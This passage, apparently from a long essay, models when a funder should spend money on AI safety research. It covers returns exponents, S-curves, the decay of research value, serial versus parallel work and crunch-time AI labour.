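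The second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that existing work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially. Increasing the work done so far by 1% then makes the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so its value doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

The remaining factors are the probability and the amount of work done so far, which matters because one extra unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. This model has no factor for nearsightedness, and including one at its median of 1.5 would raise the result to 0.99, almost an exact tie.

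Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly favour more attention to early AI. At the end of the appendix, he added that the results of both models depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

If the marginal value of research is R^(−θ), where R is the total research done, the factor of 10 in the first model becomes 10^θ. In the second model, a 1% increase in research adds an amount proportional to R, and each added unit is worth R^(−θ), so the increase is worth an amount proportional to R^(1−θ). R cancels out only when θ is 1. For any other θ, the second model's result depends on the total work, and therefore on the deadline, through a factor of 10^(θ−1).

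| Returns exponent θ | First model, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^θ | Second model, 0.22 × 3 × 10^(θ−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

Values above 1 favour work for early AI. The two models disagree, as they did in the report, only if θ is fairly close to 1. Between about 0.48 and 1.18, the first model favours work for early AI and the second favours work for late AI. Below that range both favour work for late AI, and above it both favour work for early AI.

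The estimates matter about as much as the exponent. If θ stays at 1 and only the ratio of total work varies over the range Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave, the first model's result runs from 0.46 to 9.9. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

Forecasts of AI's arrival have also moved earlier since 2015. Ord's median forecast is 2038, which implies a more than even chance that AI arrives within 20 years, so the first ratio is now above 1 instead of 0.22. If it were exactly 1 and the other medians stayed the same, the first model would favour work for early AI at every positive θ, and the second would at any θ above 0.52. The other medians have probably changed too, especially those for the amounts of work, but the earlier forecast dates make the choice of curve matter less here than it did in 2015.

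### The exponent in the reference example

On the best schedule in the reference example, the marginal value of research falls at a rate of r − h, where r is again the interest rate and h the hazard of AI arriving. If marginal value is proportional to R^(−θ), the research stock must grow at a rate of g = (r − h)/θ. In today's money, the first purchase and all later spending together cost R(0) × r/(r − g). Setting this equal to the budget of 100 gives

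R(0) = 100 × [1 − (1 − h/r)/θ].

With r = 10% and h = 6%, this is 100 × (1 − 0.4/θ).

| θ | Spent at once | Yearly growth of research | Research stock at year 10 | At year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 8% | 45 | 220 |
| 1 | 60 | 4% | 90 | 199 |
| 2 | 80 | 2% | 98 | 146 |

When returns diminish slowly, a large amount of later research is worth nearly as much per unit as a small amount of early research, so compound interest is worth waiting for. Waiting is less useful when returns diminish quickly, because the first units matter most and extra money adds little. If young fields have square-root returns, their easy discoveries run out slowly and the funder should save more, contrary to the common intuition that funders should hurry to pay for those discoveries.

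Under logarithmic returns, the hazard would have to fall from 6% to 2% to reduce the first purchase from 60 to 20. Changing the exponent from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect on the first purchase.

Using the wrong exponent does less harm than these differences suggest. The best plan could match the logarithmic plan's result with a fund of 94 if θ is really 2, or 75 if θ is really 0.5. When θ is 0.5, spending everything on the first day is a worse mistake than following the logarithmic plan, since the best plan could match that result with a fund of 56.

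When the hazard h equals the interest rate r, the formula gives an immediate purchase of 100 for every θ, which matches the earlier rule for hazards at or above r.

The formula stops working at the other end. The first purchase falls to zero at θ = 0.4, and no best schedule exists at or below that value. At θ = 0.3, for example, success is proportional to R^0.7. Saving the whole fund for another year increases it by about 10%, which increases success by about 7%, while the chance that AI arrives first reduces expected success by only about 6%. The funder therefore gains about 1% from each extra year of waiting. No schedule is best because a later purchase always beats an earlier one, but a funder who waits forever buys nothing.

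The paradox arises because R^0.7 rises without limit, while a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose instead that the probability of success follows the same curve until the stock reaches 1,000 units, when success becomes certain. There is then a best schedule, in which the funder buys about 11 units immediately and, if AI hasn't arrived, reaches the limit after 34 years. If the limit is 10,000 units, the first purchase falls to about 4 units. The best schedule therefore depends on a limit that isn't part of the power law.

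A power law with θ above 1 levels off, but like the logarithm it falls to minus infinity when there is no research. A modeller can usually ignore such faults if the stock stays in a middle range, but a fund that starts from nothing or compounds for decades may fall outside that range.

### Where other exponents could come from

A funder usually pays for the best grants first. Suppose the total cost of all grants with cost-effectiveness of at least q is proportional to q^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, in which a larger α means that excellent grants are scarcer compared with mediocre ones. After the funder has spent E, the next grant's cost-effectiveness is proportional to E^(−1/α), so the returns exponent is 1/α.

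If α = 1, doubling the standard halves the amount the funder can spend, and returns are logarithmic. If α = 2, doubling it cuts the amount to a quarter, and θ is 0.5. Cotton-Barratt's easiest-first argument corresponds roughly to α = 1.

The appropriate value of α depends partly on what the money buys. A funder who advertises for proposals may find plenty of mediocre research to support, which suggests a larger α and slowly diminishing returns. The supply of important breakthroughs may be closer to the logarithmic case. If other funders have already taken the best opportunities, the rest may all be about equally good, so marginal returns would barely fall at first.

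A Pareto distribution has a different effect when it describes the difficulty of a single problem. For a distribution with shape α, Cotton-Barratt found that if people know they have not succeeded yet, the next unit of work has an α/R chance of success, which is the same pattern as under a logarithm. If they can't tell whether they have succeeded, the marginal value falls in proportion to R^(−(1+α)), so θ is above 1. A modeller who used the 1/R pattern in the second case would recommend too much saving.

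A mathematical argument also suggests that returns to thinking or searching are slightly worse than logarithmic. Suppose a researcher generates many ideas at random and keeps the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before, whereas with logarithmic returns it would add the same amount each time.

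If idea quality has a heavy tail, so that a few ideas are much better than the rest, the quality of the best idea grows as a power of the number of ideas. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, it grows with the square root, which again gives θ = 0.5. But this works only if the researcher can recognise the best idea before trying them all out. This is difficult in AI safety, where people may not be able to test an idea properly until the dangerous system exists. The calculation also measures only idea quality, and doubling that doesn't necessarily double the chance of a safe outcome.

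### Thresholds and S-curves

All these curves have diminishing returns from the first unit, whereas an S-shaped curve has increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, argued that this shape is common when the output is a probability, as in research and development. In their example, $100,000 will not produce a sophisticated invention, while very large sums add little because an affordable invention would already exist.

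Organisations can show the same pattern. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, economies of scale outweigh diminishing returns when a charity is small, partly because growing spreads its fixed costs over more work. An idea also becomes easier to promote once many people support it.

The unknown-difficulty model contains a sharp version of this curve. Research totaling less than x, the lowest plausible difficulty, has no chance of success. The marginal value of research is highest just above x, then falls. The reference example leaves out this lower limit. Including it, while keeping the upper limit far away, changes when a small fund should start.

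Suppose the funder waits until the fund has grown to M and then follows the usual plan, buying M × h/r of research immediately and letting the stock grow at r − h. Averaged over later arrival dates, the chance of success is proportional to

ln(M/x) + ln(h/r) + r/h − 1.

Waiting slightly longer adds r to this expression each year, while the chance that AI arrives first costs h times its current value. The two balance when the expression equals r/h, which gives

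M = e × (r/h) × x,

where e is about 2.72. With the reference numbers, the funder should wait until the fund is about 4.5 times the lowest plausible difficulty. The first purchase then equals e × x, whatever the interest rate and hazard, as long as h is below r.

A fund of 100 is large enough to start at once if x is below about 22. If x is 50, the funder should save everything for 8.2 years, until the fund reaches about 226, and then buy 136 units. AI has a 39% chance of arriving during the wait, but the overall chance of success is still 20% higher, in relative terms, than if the funder had bought 60 units on the first day.

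The rule that a funder should spend at once when the hazard is at or above the interest rate fails here too. Suppose the hazard is 12% and x is 50, so that spending the whole fund of 100 would buy only twice the minimum. A year's interest would raise the chance of success by about 14%, more than the roughly 12% lost to the hazard. The funder should wait 1.4 years. The rule holds for every exponent in the power law but not for every plausible curve.

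*Endogenous Poverty Traps in Continuous Time* (2026) models a similar decision, in which people can pay a fixed cost to signal their ability and move to a more productive position. In one case, a person who can just afford the cost does better to wait until their wealth reaches a higher level, called a Skiba threshold, and then pay at the first opportunity. If the productivity gain is large enough, or the better position is likely to last long enough, they should pay as soon as they can afford it. The best choice depends on the parameters, much as the safety funder's depends on the size of the fund relative to x.

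Increasing returns lead to all-or-nothing plans only in some cases. *A Non Convex Singular Stochastic Control Problem and its Related Optimal Stopping* (2014) considers a firm whose investments are irreversible and whose costs don't have the usual convex shape. For some parameter values, the firm should either invest nothing or go straight to full capacity. For others, it should follow the ordinary policy of investing just enough to keep capacity above a certain level.

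The effect of impatience on a threshold also depends on the alternative to acting. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2025) studied an economy with increasing returns at low levels of capital and diminishing returns at high levels. Below a critical starting stock, the best path leads to a lower long-run level of capital. This critical stock rises with the discount rate, so a more impatient society needs more capital before further growth is worth the sacrifice. For the safety funder, a higher hazard instead lowers the fund needed to start. The funder should wait until the fund reaches about nine times x at a hazard of 3%, but only 4.5 times x at 6%. The effects differ because the society would otherwise consume today, whereas the funder would otherwise save, and saving becomes less attractive as the hazard rises.

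S-curves affect how a funder divides money among projects as well as when to spend it. In one example, Bobtcheff and colleagues gave two identical projects the benefit curve x²/(x² + 2(1 − x)²), where x is a project's funding and 1 unit makes success certain. With a budget of up to 1, the funder should put everything into one project. Spending a full unit this way guarantees one success, while splitting it equally gives each project only a one-in-three chance. Equal funding becomes best only when the budget exceeds about 1.2. So a small safety fund might do better to concentrate on one line of research than to spread its money across several.

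If the funder's only aim is the highest expected impact, increasing returns may even justify gambling. *concave and convex altruism* discusses the extreme case of taking all the money to a roulette table. A bet that loses money on average can still be worthwhile if winning would carry the fund over a threshold. But the same discussion notes that people rarely know what it costs to reach the threshold, and this uncertainty may make returns look diminishing in advance even if the true curve has a sudden step. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) makes a similar point about the limit on how much a charity can usefully spend. Even if the limit is sharp, the expected value of donations declines smoothly for a donor who doesn't know where it is.

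How well this reply works depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose the difficulty of making AI safe follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If m is the median difficulty and σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, the returns exponent at a stock of R is

θ(R) = 1 + ln(R/m)/σ².

At the median difficulty the exponent is 1, so returns are locally logarithmic no matter how uncertain the funder is. Away from the median, the exponent depends heavily on how uncertain the funder is. A negative exponent means increasing returns.

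| Typical error in the estimate of difficulty (one standard deviation) | θ at a tenth of the median | θ at ten times the median | Increasing returns end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 30% of the median |
| Factor of 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5% of the median |
| Factor of 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Practically zero |

A funder whose estimate of the problem's difficulty could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 can safely model returns as logarithmic over a very wide range. A funder who knows the difficulty to within a factor of 3 faces an S-curve, and may have good reason to save until the fund can buy a substantial share of the required research. The choice between a logarithm and an S-curve therefore depends partly on how precisely people know the difficulty.

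*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a log-normal distribution for the amount of research required, which produces an S-curve, and its results include long periods without spending. With a median AGI date 100 years away, the best plan spends nothing for the first 50 years and then about 1% of the fund a year. This delay could come from the S-curve, from the model's log-normal distribution for the date of AGI, which makes arrival in the near future very unlikely, or from both. In the reference example, a hazard of zero today is enough to reduce immediate spending to zero, even with logarithmic returns. Running the model again with a constant hazard would show how much of the delay comes from the S-curve.

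## Safety knowledge as a lasting stock or as a continuing effort

In the reference example, every unit of research keeps protecting until AI arrives. This assumption suits a mathematical proof, or a training method that other researchers can reuse for free, but not a team that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour, because the monitoring stops when the team is no longer paid. Political influence also needs renewing, since officials leave office and new companies appear. A timing model can treat such work as a flow, meaning effort that protects only while someone is paying for it.

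### The reference example as a pure flow

Suppose all safety work is a flow, and keep everything else in the example the same. The chance of success when AI arrives in year t now depends on spending in that year alone:

V = ∫ h e^(−ht) F(x(t)) dt.

Money spent in year t costs e^(−rt) in today's money and helps only if AI arrives then. On the best plan, value is again proportional to cost in every year:

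h e^(−ht) F′(x(t)) = μ e^(−rt).

If marginal value is proportional to x^(−θ), spending grows at g = (r − h)/θ, the same rate as the research stock did. In today's money, a stream of spending that starts at x(0) a year and grows at g costs x(0)/(r − g). The funder can therefore spend a constant share of the fund each year, equal to

r − g = r − (r − h)/θ.

With logarithmic returns, this share is h, or 6% a year. The two models differ only in the equation that relates protection to spending, but the flow funder starts by spending at a rate of 6 a year, while the funder of lasting research spends 60 on the first day.

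The gap is even wider at a hazard of 12%, which is above the interest rate. The funder of lasting research spends everything at once, while the flow funder spends 12% of the fund a year and the fund shrinks by only 2% a year.

Mistaking one form for the other is expensive, especially when a funder treats a flow as a stock. Starting with 100, that funder spends 60 on a moment's protection and has 40 left for all later years. The best plan could achieve the same result with a fund of 40. A funder who makes the opposite mistake, spending 6% a year on research that lasts, does as well as the best plan would with a fund of 69. If the two forms seem equally likely, spending 6% a year is therefore the safer rule.

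### The patient funder's rule

The flow rule is the formula that *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives for the best yearly share, with the hazard h in place of the discount rate δ and θ in place of η. That essay traces the formula to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, derives it for a household that spends a fixed budget over an unlimited future. Trammell also shows that, in the notation used here, a best schedule exists only if h is greater than r(1 − θ). With the reference numbers, θ must be above 0.4, the same limit as for lasting research.

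At θ = 1, the interest rate drops out of the rule because two effects cancel. A higher rate makes later spending cheaper, which favors waiting, but it also makes the funder richer, which favors spending more in every year, including this one. The first effect is stronger when θ is below 1, and the second is stronger when θ is above 1.

For lasting research, the interest rate matters even when returns are logarithmic (θ = 1). Holding a unit of lasting research costs the funder the interest the same money would have earned, so a higher rate makes holding it more expensive. The interest rate therefore drops out only when the modeller assumes both logarithmic returns and research that is a flow.

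Trammell is known for advocating patient philanthropy, the idea that some donors should invest for decades or centuries before giving. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to $125,000 in 100 years. With logarithmic returns, a donor with a discount rate of 0.5% would give away 0.5% of the fund each year.

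Under the same rule, the safety funder should spend twelve times as fast, because the hazard of AI's arrival acts as a discount rate. At a hazard of 6% a year, the chance that AI has not arrived after a century is about 1 in 400, so the $125,000 is worth about $310 on average, less than the original $1,000.

The rule also assumes that nobody else pays for the same work. Trammell studies two funders who support the same cause but have different discount rates. The benefit at each moment depends on their combined spending. The game has many equilibria, but he singles out one in which the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder takes over later.

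Suppose two funders each have 50, returns are logarithmic, and the funders' discount rates are 12% and 6%. If each were the only funder, the impatient one would start by spending 6 a year and the patient one 3. When both are funding, the impatient one starts at about 11 a year and the patient one spends nothing for the first 6.6 years. The mathematics is the same if the funders are equally patient but disagree about the hazard. A funder with longer timelines than everyone else may therefore have good reason to delay spending, even when it would spend every year under the single-funder rule.

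### Research that gradually loses value

Most safety research probably lies between a permanent stock and a pure flow. Let d be the decay rate, the fraction of the research stock that loses its value each year. The stock equation becomes

dR/dt = x − dR.

Holding a unit of research for a year now costs r in lost interest plus d in replacement. The decay rate doesn't affect how fast the stock should grow, which is still g = (r − h)/θ. To keep it growing at that rate, the funder must spend (g + d)R(t) a year. In today's money, the first purchase and all later spending together cost R(0) × (r + d)/(r − g). Setting this equal to the budget gives the share of the fund to spend at once:

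(r − g)/(r + d).

The table shows the results for logarithmic returns. The last column shows how large a fund the best plan would need to match the result of spending all 100 on the first day.

| Decay rate d | Half-life of research | Spent at once | Yearly spending after that, at first | Fund that matches spending all 100 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60 | 2.4 | 86 |
| 3% | 23 years | 46 | 3.2 | 67 |
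| 12% | 5.8 years | 27 | 4.4 | 25 |
| 25% | 2.8 years | 17 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Pure flow | None | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

In every row, the funder spends 6% of the remaining fund each year after the first purchase, so the decay rate changes the spending plan only through the size of that purchase. Spending everything on the first day is a small mistake if research lasts, but a very large one if research has a half-life of six years.

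Over the ranges considered so far, the returns exponent θ affects the first purchase more than the decay rate d does. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.5 divides the first purchase by 3 at any decay rate, while raising d from 0 to 12% divides it by 2.2 at any exponent.

Decay also raises the minimum hazard at which a funder should spend everything at once, from the interest rate r to r + θd. With logarithmic returns and 3% decay, a hazard of 12% is below this minimum, so the funder spends 92 at once and keeps 8 to replace research that goes out of date.

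### A guess at the decay rate

To estimate the decay rate, Cook and Corlouer asked what fraction of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and guessed 1% to 30%. Their published calculation gives a decay rate of 12% for both ends of that range, which can't be right. Over the 38 years they used, the rate is 12% if 1% stays useful and 3.2% if 30% does. But they were writing in 2022, only 28 years before 2050. Correcting this gives rates of 16.4% and 4.3%, and the first purchase is 23 or 42.

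For safety research as a whole, they chose a decay rate of 3%, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. As the rate rises across that interval, the first purchase falls from 55 to 20. These are rough judgments. Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the model's inputs, and sometimes only five.

They expected influence over AI developers to fade much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the developers a funder influences may lose ground to others. Their interval for this half-life runs from about three months to just under five years. At the short end, influence is almost a pure flow, and the first purchase would be only 2.

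### What has carried over to newer models

Research since 2025 gives some idea of what lasts, although it mostly measures something other than the value of safety research.

A tool can become less useful over time even if the method for making it still works. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, both to test models and to supply the reward signal in training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge became less accurate on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Retraining the judges on the newer answers with the same methods improved them in every case. The judges are therefore closer to a flow, while the methods are closer to a stock. A modeller's choice of d depends on whether the judges or the methods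 count as the research.

Measurements of what models can do probably lose value fastest. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study came out, and 35 of the studies included at least one model family that already had a successor. Iacono suggests that findings about how models fail may persist even when the models' scores change, and that findings about people and institutions often last longer. This ordering is a proposal, and Iacono chose not to estimate a general decay rate.

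Language models may also be falling out of use more quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how often scientists used 62 language models as research tools. With each later release year, a model's use stayed above half its peak for 23% less time. Trišović calls specialising in any single model "a depreciating investment".

If safety findings lost their value as fast as models fall out of use, their decay rate d would double in under three years, and treating it as constant would be wrong. But a finding can remain true after people stop using the model. The sample also leaves out models whose use is still rising, which could make recent lifespans look too short. The trend held, though, when Trišović varied the minimum age for inclusion.

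Citations give a similar impression of rapid decay, but a field's growth can produce this pattern without any loss of value. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, studied papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the 2025 papers, 62% of citations were to work less than two years old. If a field grows by 63% a year, 62% of its papers are less than two years old, so an author who cited them at random would produce the same figure.

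Researchers also overlook old work that is still useful. Gehrmann tested a small, three-year-old program for scoring translations on a recent benchmark for reward models. On translations from English into Chinese it scored 86%, against 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. It was well behind on translations into English, so it was not a general replacement. But the paper that introduced the benchmark had called for more sophisticated methods without testing any program of this kind. Cook and Corlouer count forgotten research as decayed research, and for a funder the effect is the same. Unlike a real change in technology, though, forgetting is something a funder could reduce by paying for good surveys and maintained software.

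### Changes of paradigm

The decay formula assumes a steady loss each year, but knowledge may lose value mainly when the technology changes. Gan ties the loss to gains in AI capability, so knowledge doesn't fade while development is paused. A paradigm change, such as a move away from language models, could make a lot of research useless at once. Work on reading a model's written reasoning would be worth little for a system that doesn't write any. Tests that need only a system's inputs and outputs would be easier to reuse.

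To see how much a sudden loss matters, suppose that changes of paradigm come at random at a rate of d a year. Each one wipes out the whole research stock but leaves the fund untouched. The chance that a piece of research is still useful after t years is e^(−dt), exactly the fraction that remains under gradual decay. With logarithmic returns, the share f to spend at once solves

h/f = r + d/(1 − f).

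With sudden losses, the funder spends 40 at once at d = 3%, compared with 46 under gradual decay. At d = 12% the figures are 23 and 27. The funder keeps a little more in reserve when losses are sudden because only unspent money can pay for rebuilding. In this case the functional form matters less than the value of d. Treating sudden losses as gradual decay changes the first purchase by about a seventh, while raising d from 3% to 12% cuts it by about 40%.

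### Old work with obsolete results

Research can remain useful after its results are out of date. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. As Gehrmann recounts, researchers introduced it in 2017 for games and robotics. Others used it to train a model to summarise text in 2020, and then to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. The method carried over to a very different kind of system, although the early results on games are of little use for understanding a modern language model.

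Old studies can also make new ones cheaper. Researchers can rerun a well-designed experiment on a new model, and an established field attracts people who would otherwise work on something else. Suppose replacing a unit of outdated research costs a fraction c of its original price. The yearly cost of holding a unit then falls from r + d to r + cd, so the share to spend at once becomes (r − g)/(r + cd). If d is 12% and c is a quarter, the funder spends 46 at once instead of 27, the same as if research decayed at 3% a year.

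Old research can make later work more expensive as well as cheaper. Cook and Corlouer note that newcomers may need more and more time to learn what is already known, and that progress may come to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They were unsure which effect on cost was stronger and assumed the two cancelled out. If replacing outdated research costs 1.5 times its original price, the first purchase at 12% decay falls to 21.

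## Whether a large late workforce can replace early years of work

The reference example assumes that the funder can buy any amount of research in a day, which no real research team could supply. This assumption matters most for a funder who plans to save now and hire an enormous workforce, human or artificial, shortly before AI arrives.

### Work that takes 25 years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces. Different people can also do these at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

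Forty people who start today can finish everything in 25 years, with four on the serial chunks and 36 on the parallel work. If AGI is 26 years away, they finish with a year to spare. If AGI comes two years sooner than that, it arrives a year before the serial chunks are finished, even if the work that sped it up also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Hiring a thousand more people in year 20 would not shorten the five years that the serial chunks still need.

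Suppose a person-year costs one unit of money and the interest rate is 10%. The four serial researchers must start within the year and cost 37 in today's money. The parallel work costs 330 if 36 people start at once, but 87 if the funder waits until year 21 and hires 180 people. So the best plan is to pay for the four serial researchers now and save for the parallel work.

The case for starting the serial work is stronger if AI's arrival date is unknown. Under the constant hazard of 6% a year, there is a 22% chance that AI takes at least 25 years to arrive. Starting a year later lowers the chance of having 25 years for the work to 21%, and the funder gains only some interest on four salaries. The comparison of h with r, which decided many of the results in earlier sections, hardly matters here.

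A lot then depends on how much safety research is serial. Soares's main candidate for serial work is theory, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He argues that fields often advance when a new generation grows up with a half-right framework and sees past it, which may have to happen several times. He thinks observing how current systems behave is much easier to divide among many people. A commenter objected that engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime, and another replied that safety research isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. A large number of engineers could help once somebody has worked out how to do it at all. Another practical difficulty is that people may need the results of parallel work to find out which serial work is worth doing.

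The 25 years are also years of work at human speed. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person might finish a chunk in two and a half years, while ten researchers at human speed would still need 25. Ord's median date of 2038 leaves less than half the time that one chunk needs at human speed. On Soares's numbers, success by that date would require faster researchers, not just more of them.

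### When more workers help a little

A milder assumption is that each extra worker adds to output, but by less than the one before. Let research output in a year be x^p, where x is spending and p is the parallelisation exponent. Doubling spending then doubles output if p = 1, but raises it by 41% if p = 0.5 and by only 7% if p = 0.1.

Suppose AI arrives at a known date. The funder then wants the largest possible stock on that date. One more unit of money in year t buys p x^(p − 1) units of research and costs e^(−rt) in today's money. On the best plan, the research bought per unit of today's money is the same in every year:

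p x^(p − 1) = μ e^(−rt), so x^(1 − p) = (p/μ) e^(rt).

Spending therefore grows at r/(1 − p) a year. As p approaches 1, this rate grows without limit, which matches the earlier result that the funder should spend everything on the last day.

In today's money, spending grows at r/(1 − p) − r, which equals rp/(1 − p). Over a 20-year period, the first ten years therefore receive 1/(1 + e^(10rp/(1 − p))) of the initial fund. The last column of the table shows the fund needed to pay for as much research in 18 years as a fund of 100 pays for in 20.

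| Parallelisation exponent p | Yearly growth of spending | Share of initial fund spent in first ten years | Fund needed if AI comes two years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 47% | 286 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 39% | 143 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% | 127 |
| 0.9 | 100% | About 0.01% | 122 |

Under a power law, more money can always make up for lost years, though at p = 0.1 doing so would cost nearly three times the fund. In Soares's example, no sum is large enough. Both forms represent research as hard to speed up, but for most values of p they lead to very different advice about losing two years.

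All the shares in the table are below half, as they are for every p between 0 and 1 when the date is known and the interest rate is positive. A power law can spread work out more evenly, but it can't by itself justify front-loading. An argument for front-loading from serial depth needs a minimum duration like Soares's or uncertainty about the date.

Published models use this form. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* puts an exponent of 1/2 on the computing power used for capability research. In its scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every twelve.

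### Speed of work and size of the stock

The exponent p is easy to confuse with the returns exponent θ because both describe diminishing returns. But p describes how much is lost by hurrying, while θ applies to the accumulated stock. When the date is known, p determines the whole schedule and θ has no effect on it.

Historical data may not tell the two apart. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up technology, uses a standard equation for technological progress. With p in place of the essay's own symbol, it is

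(dA/dt)/A = α S^p A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. In steady growth, technology grows at p/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The essay notes that this makes p hard to separate from β.

If the number of researchers has grown at 4% a year and technology at 1%, then p = 0.25 with β = 1 and p = 0.75 with β = 3 both fit this history. A funder facing a known date 20 years away would spend 42% of the initial fund in the first ten years under the first pair and 5% under the second. β does not affect these percentages, because the equation can be rearranged so that the rate of change of A^β equals αβS^p, and the final level of technology then depends only on the total of S^p over the years.

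Under a constant hazard, both kinds of diminishing returns matter. When spending grows steadily at g, the research stock grows at pg. The value of another unit of research then falls at h + θpg, and the amount of research that another unit of money buys falls at (1 − p)g. Together they must fall at r, so

g = (r − h)/(1 − p + pθ).

With logarithmic returns (θ = 1), long-run spending grows at 4% a year for every p, so p mainly affects early spending. The reference funder spends about 62 in the first year, nearly all of it on the first day. In a numerical solution of the same example with p = 0.5, first-year spending falls to about a quarter of the fund, because even a very large amount spent in one day now buys almost no research. Spending over the first ten years is nearly the same, at about 75% of the initial fund (in today's money) against 78%. In this case, poor parallelisation justifies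 smoother spending but very little delay.

### A ceiling on useful workers

Under a power law, a funder with enough money can still get any amount of research done in a day. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. He gives the example of a robot factory, which won't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers join the team, because people have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

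Trammell proposes a limit in place of the power law. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort that people or machines supply and the effort that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools parallelisation technology, such as the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Two things lower the limit in AI research: experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and researchers must avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI system may be easy to coordinate, but they tend to share the same biases, which Trammell illustrates by suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

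If there is a ceiling on how much money the field can use each year, a funder who knows when AI will arrive should wait until a certain date and then spend at the ceiling, instead of following a smooth schedule. Suppose AI arrives in 20 years, the fund is 100, and the field can use at most 50 units of money a year, each of which buys a unit of research. The funder should spend nothing for 10.9 years and then spend 50 a year. If the field can use only 20 a year, spending should start after 4.5 years. A funder who can raise the ceiling could also use early money to do that, for example by paying for tools that let a later workforce work in parallel. The power law leaves out this use of early money.

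*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI can do all AI research and development, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger. If safety research got the same increase for a single year, a power law would make that year worth 1.6 ordinary years at p = 0.1, 10 at p = 0.5 and 63 at p = 0.9. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing workforce might do the most divisible tasks first. In that case p would fall as the workforce grew, and a value measured on small teams would be too high. The automated researchers would also be smarter and faster than today's, and greater speed shortens serial work, which adding researchers does not.

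### Adding or multiplying

In the models so far, a unit of research counts the same whether it is done early or late. But early work may change what later work can achieve. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Gietelink Oldenziel discusses a claim he sometimes hears, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", the short period when AI is rapidly speeding up research, so work done today is marginal. He argues that people who say this are assuming an additive model, in which solving the problem takes a certain amount of research, humans do some of it, AI does more, and only the total matters.

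In his multiplicative model, human experts become managers of AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well the humans can direct the AI researchers and judge their results. The better the humans understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI. He suggests that a unit of understanding built today might be worth ten times as much at crunch time. He calls both models highly simplified.

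Suppose there are 10 units of early human work and 1,000 units of late AI work. In the additive model, the total is 1,010, and 10% more early work raises the total by 0.1%. In a simple multiplicative model, output is the square root of the product, or 100, and 10% more early work raises output by 4.9%. In the multiplicative model, one extra unit of early work raises output as much as 100 extra units of late work.

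Some tasks may stay closed to AI for a while, which suggests another form. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI does a share α of the tasks and L units of human labour do the rest. If AI labour is a poor substitute for human labour, research capacity has a ceiling even with unlimited AI labour:

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. The square-root product corresponds to σ = 1, and the additive model to an infinite σ. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times L when 90% of tasks are automated and 10,000 times L when 99% are. More AI labour only moves research closer to this ceiling, which rises when more capable AI takes over more tasks.

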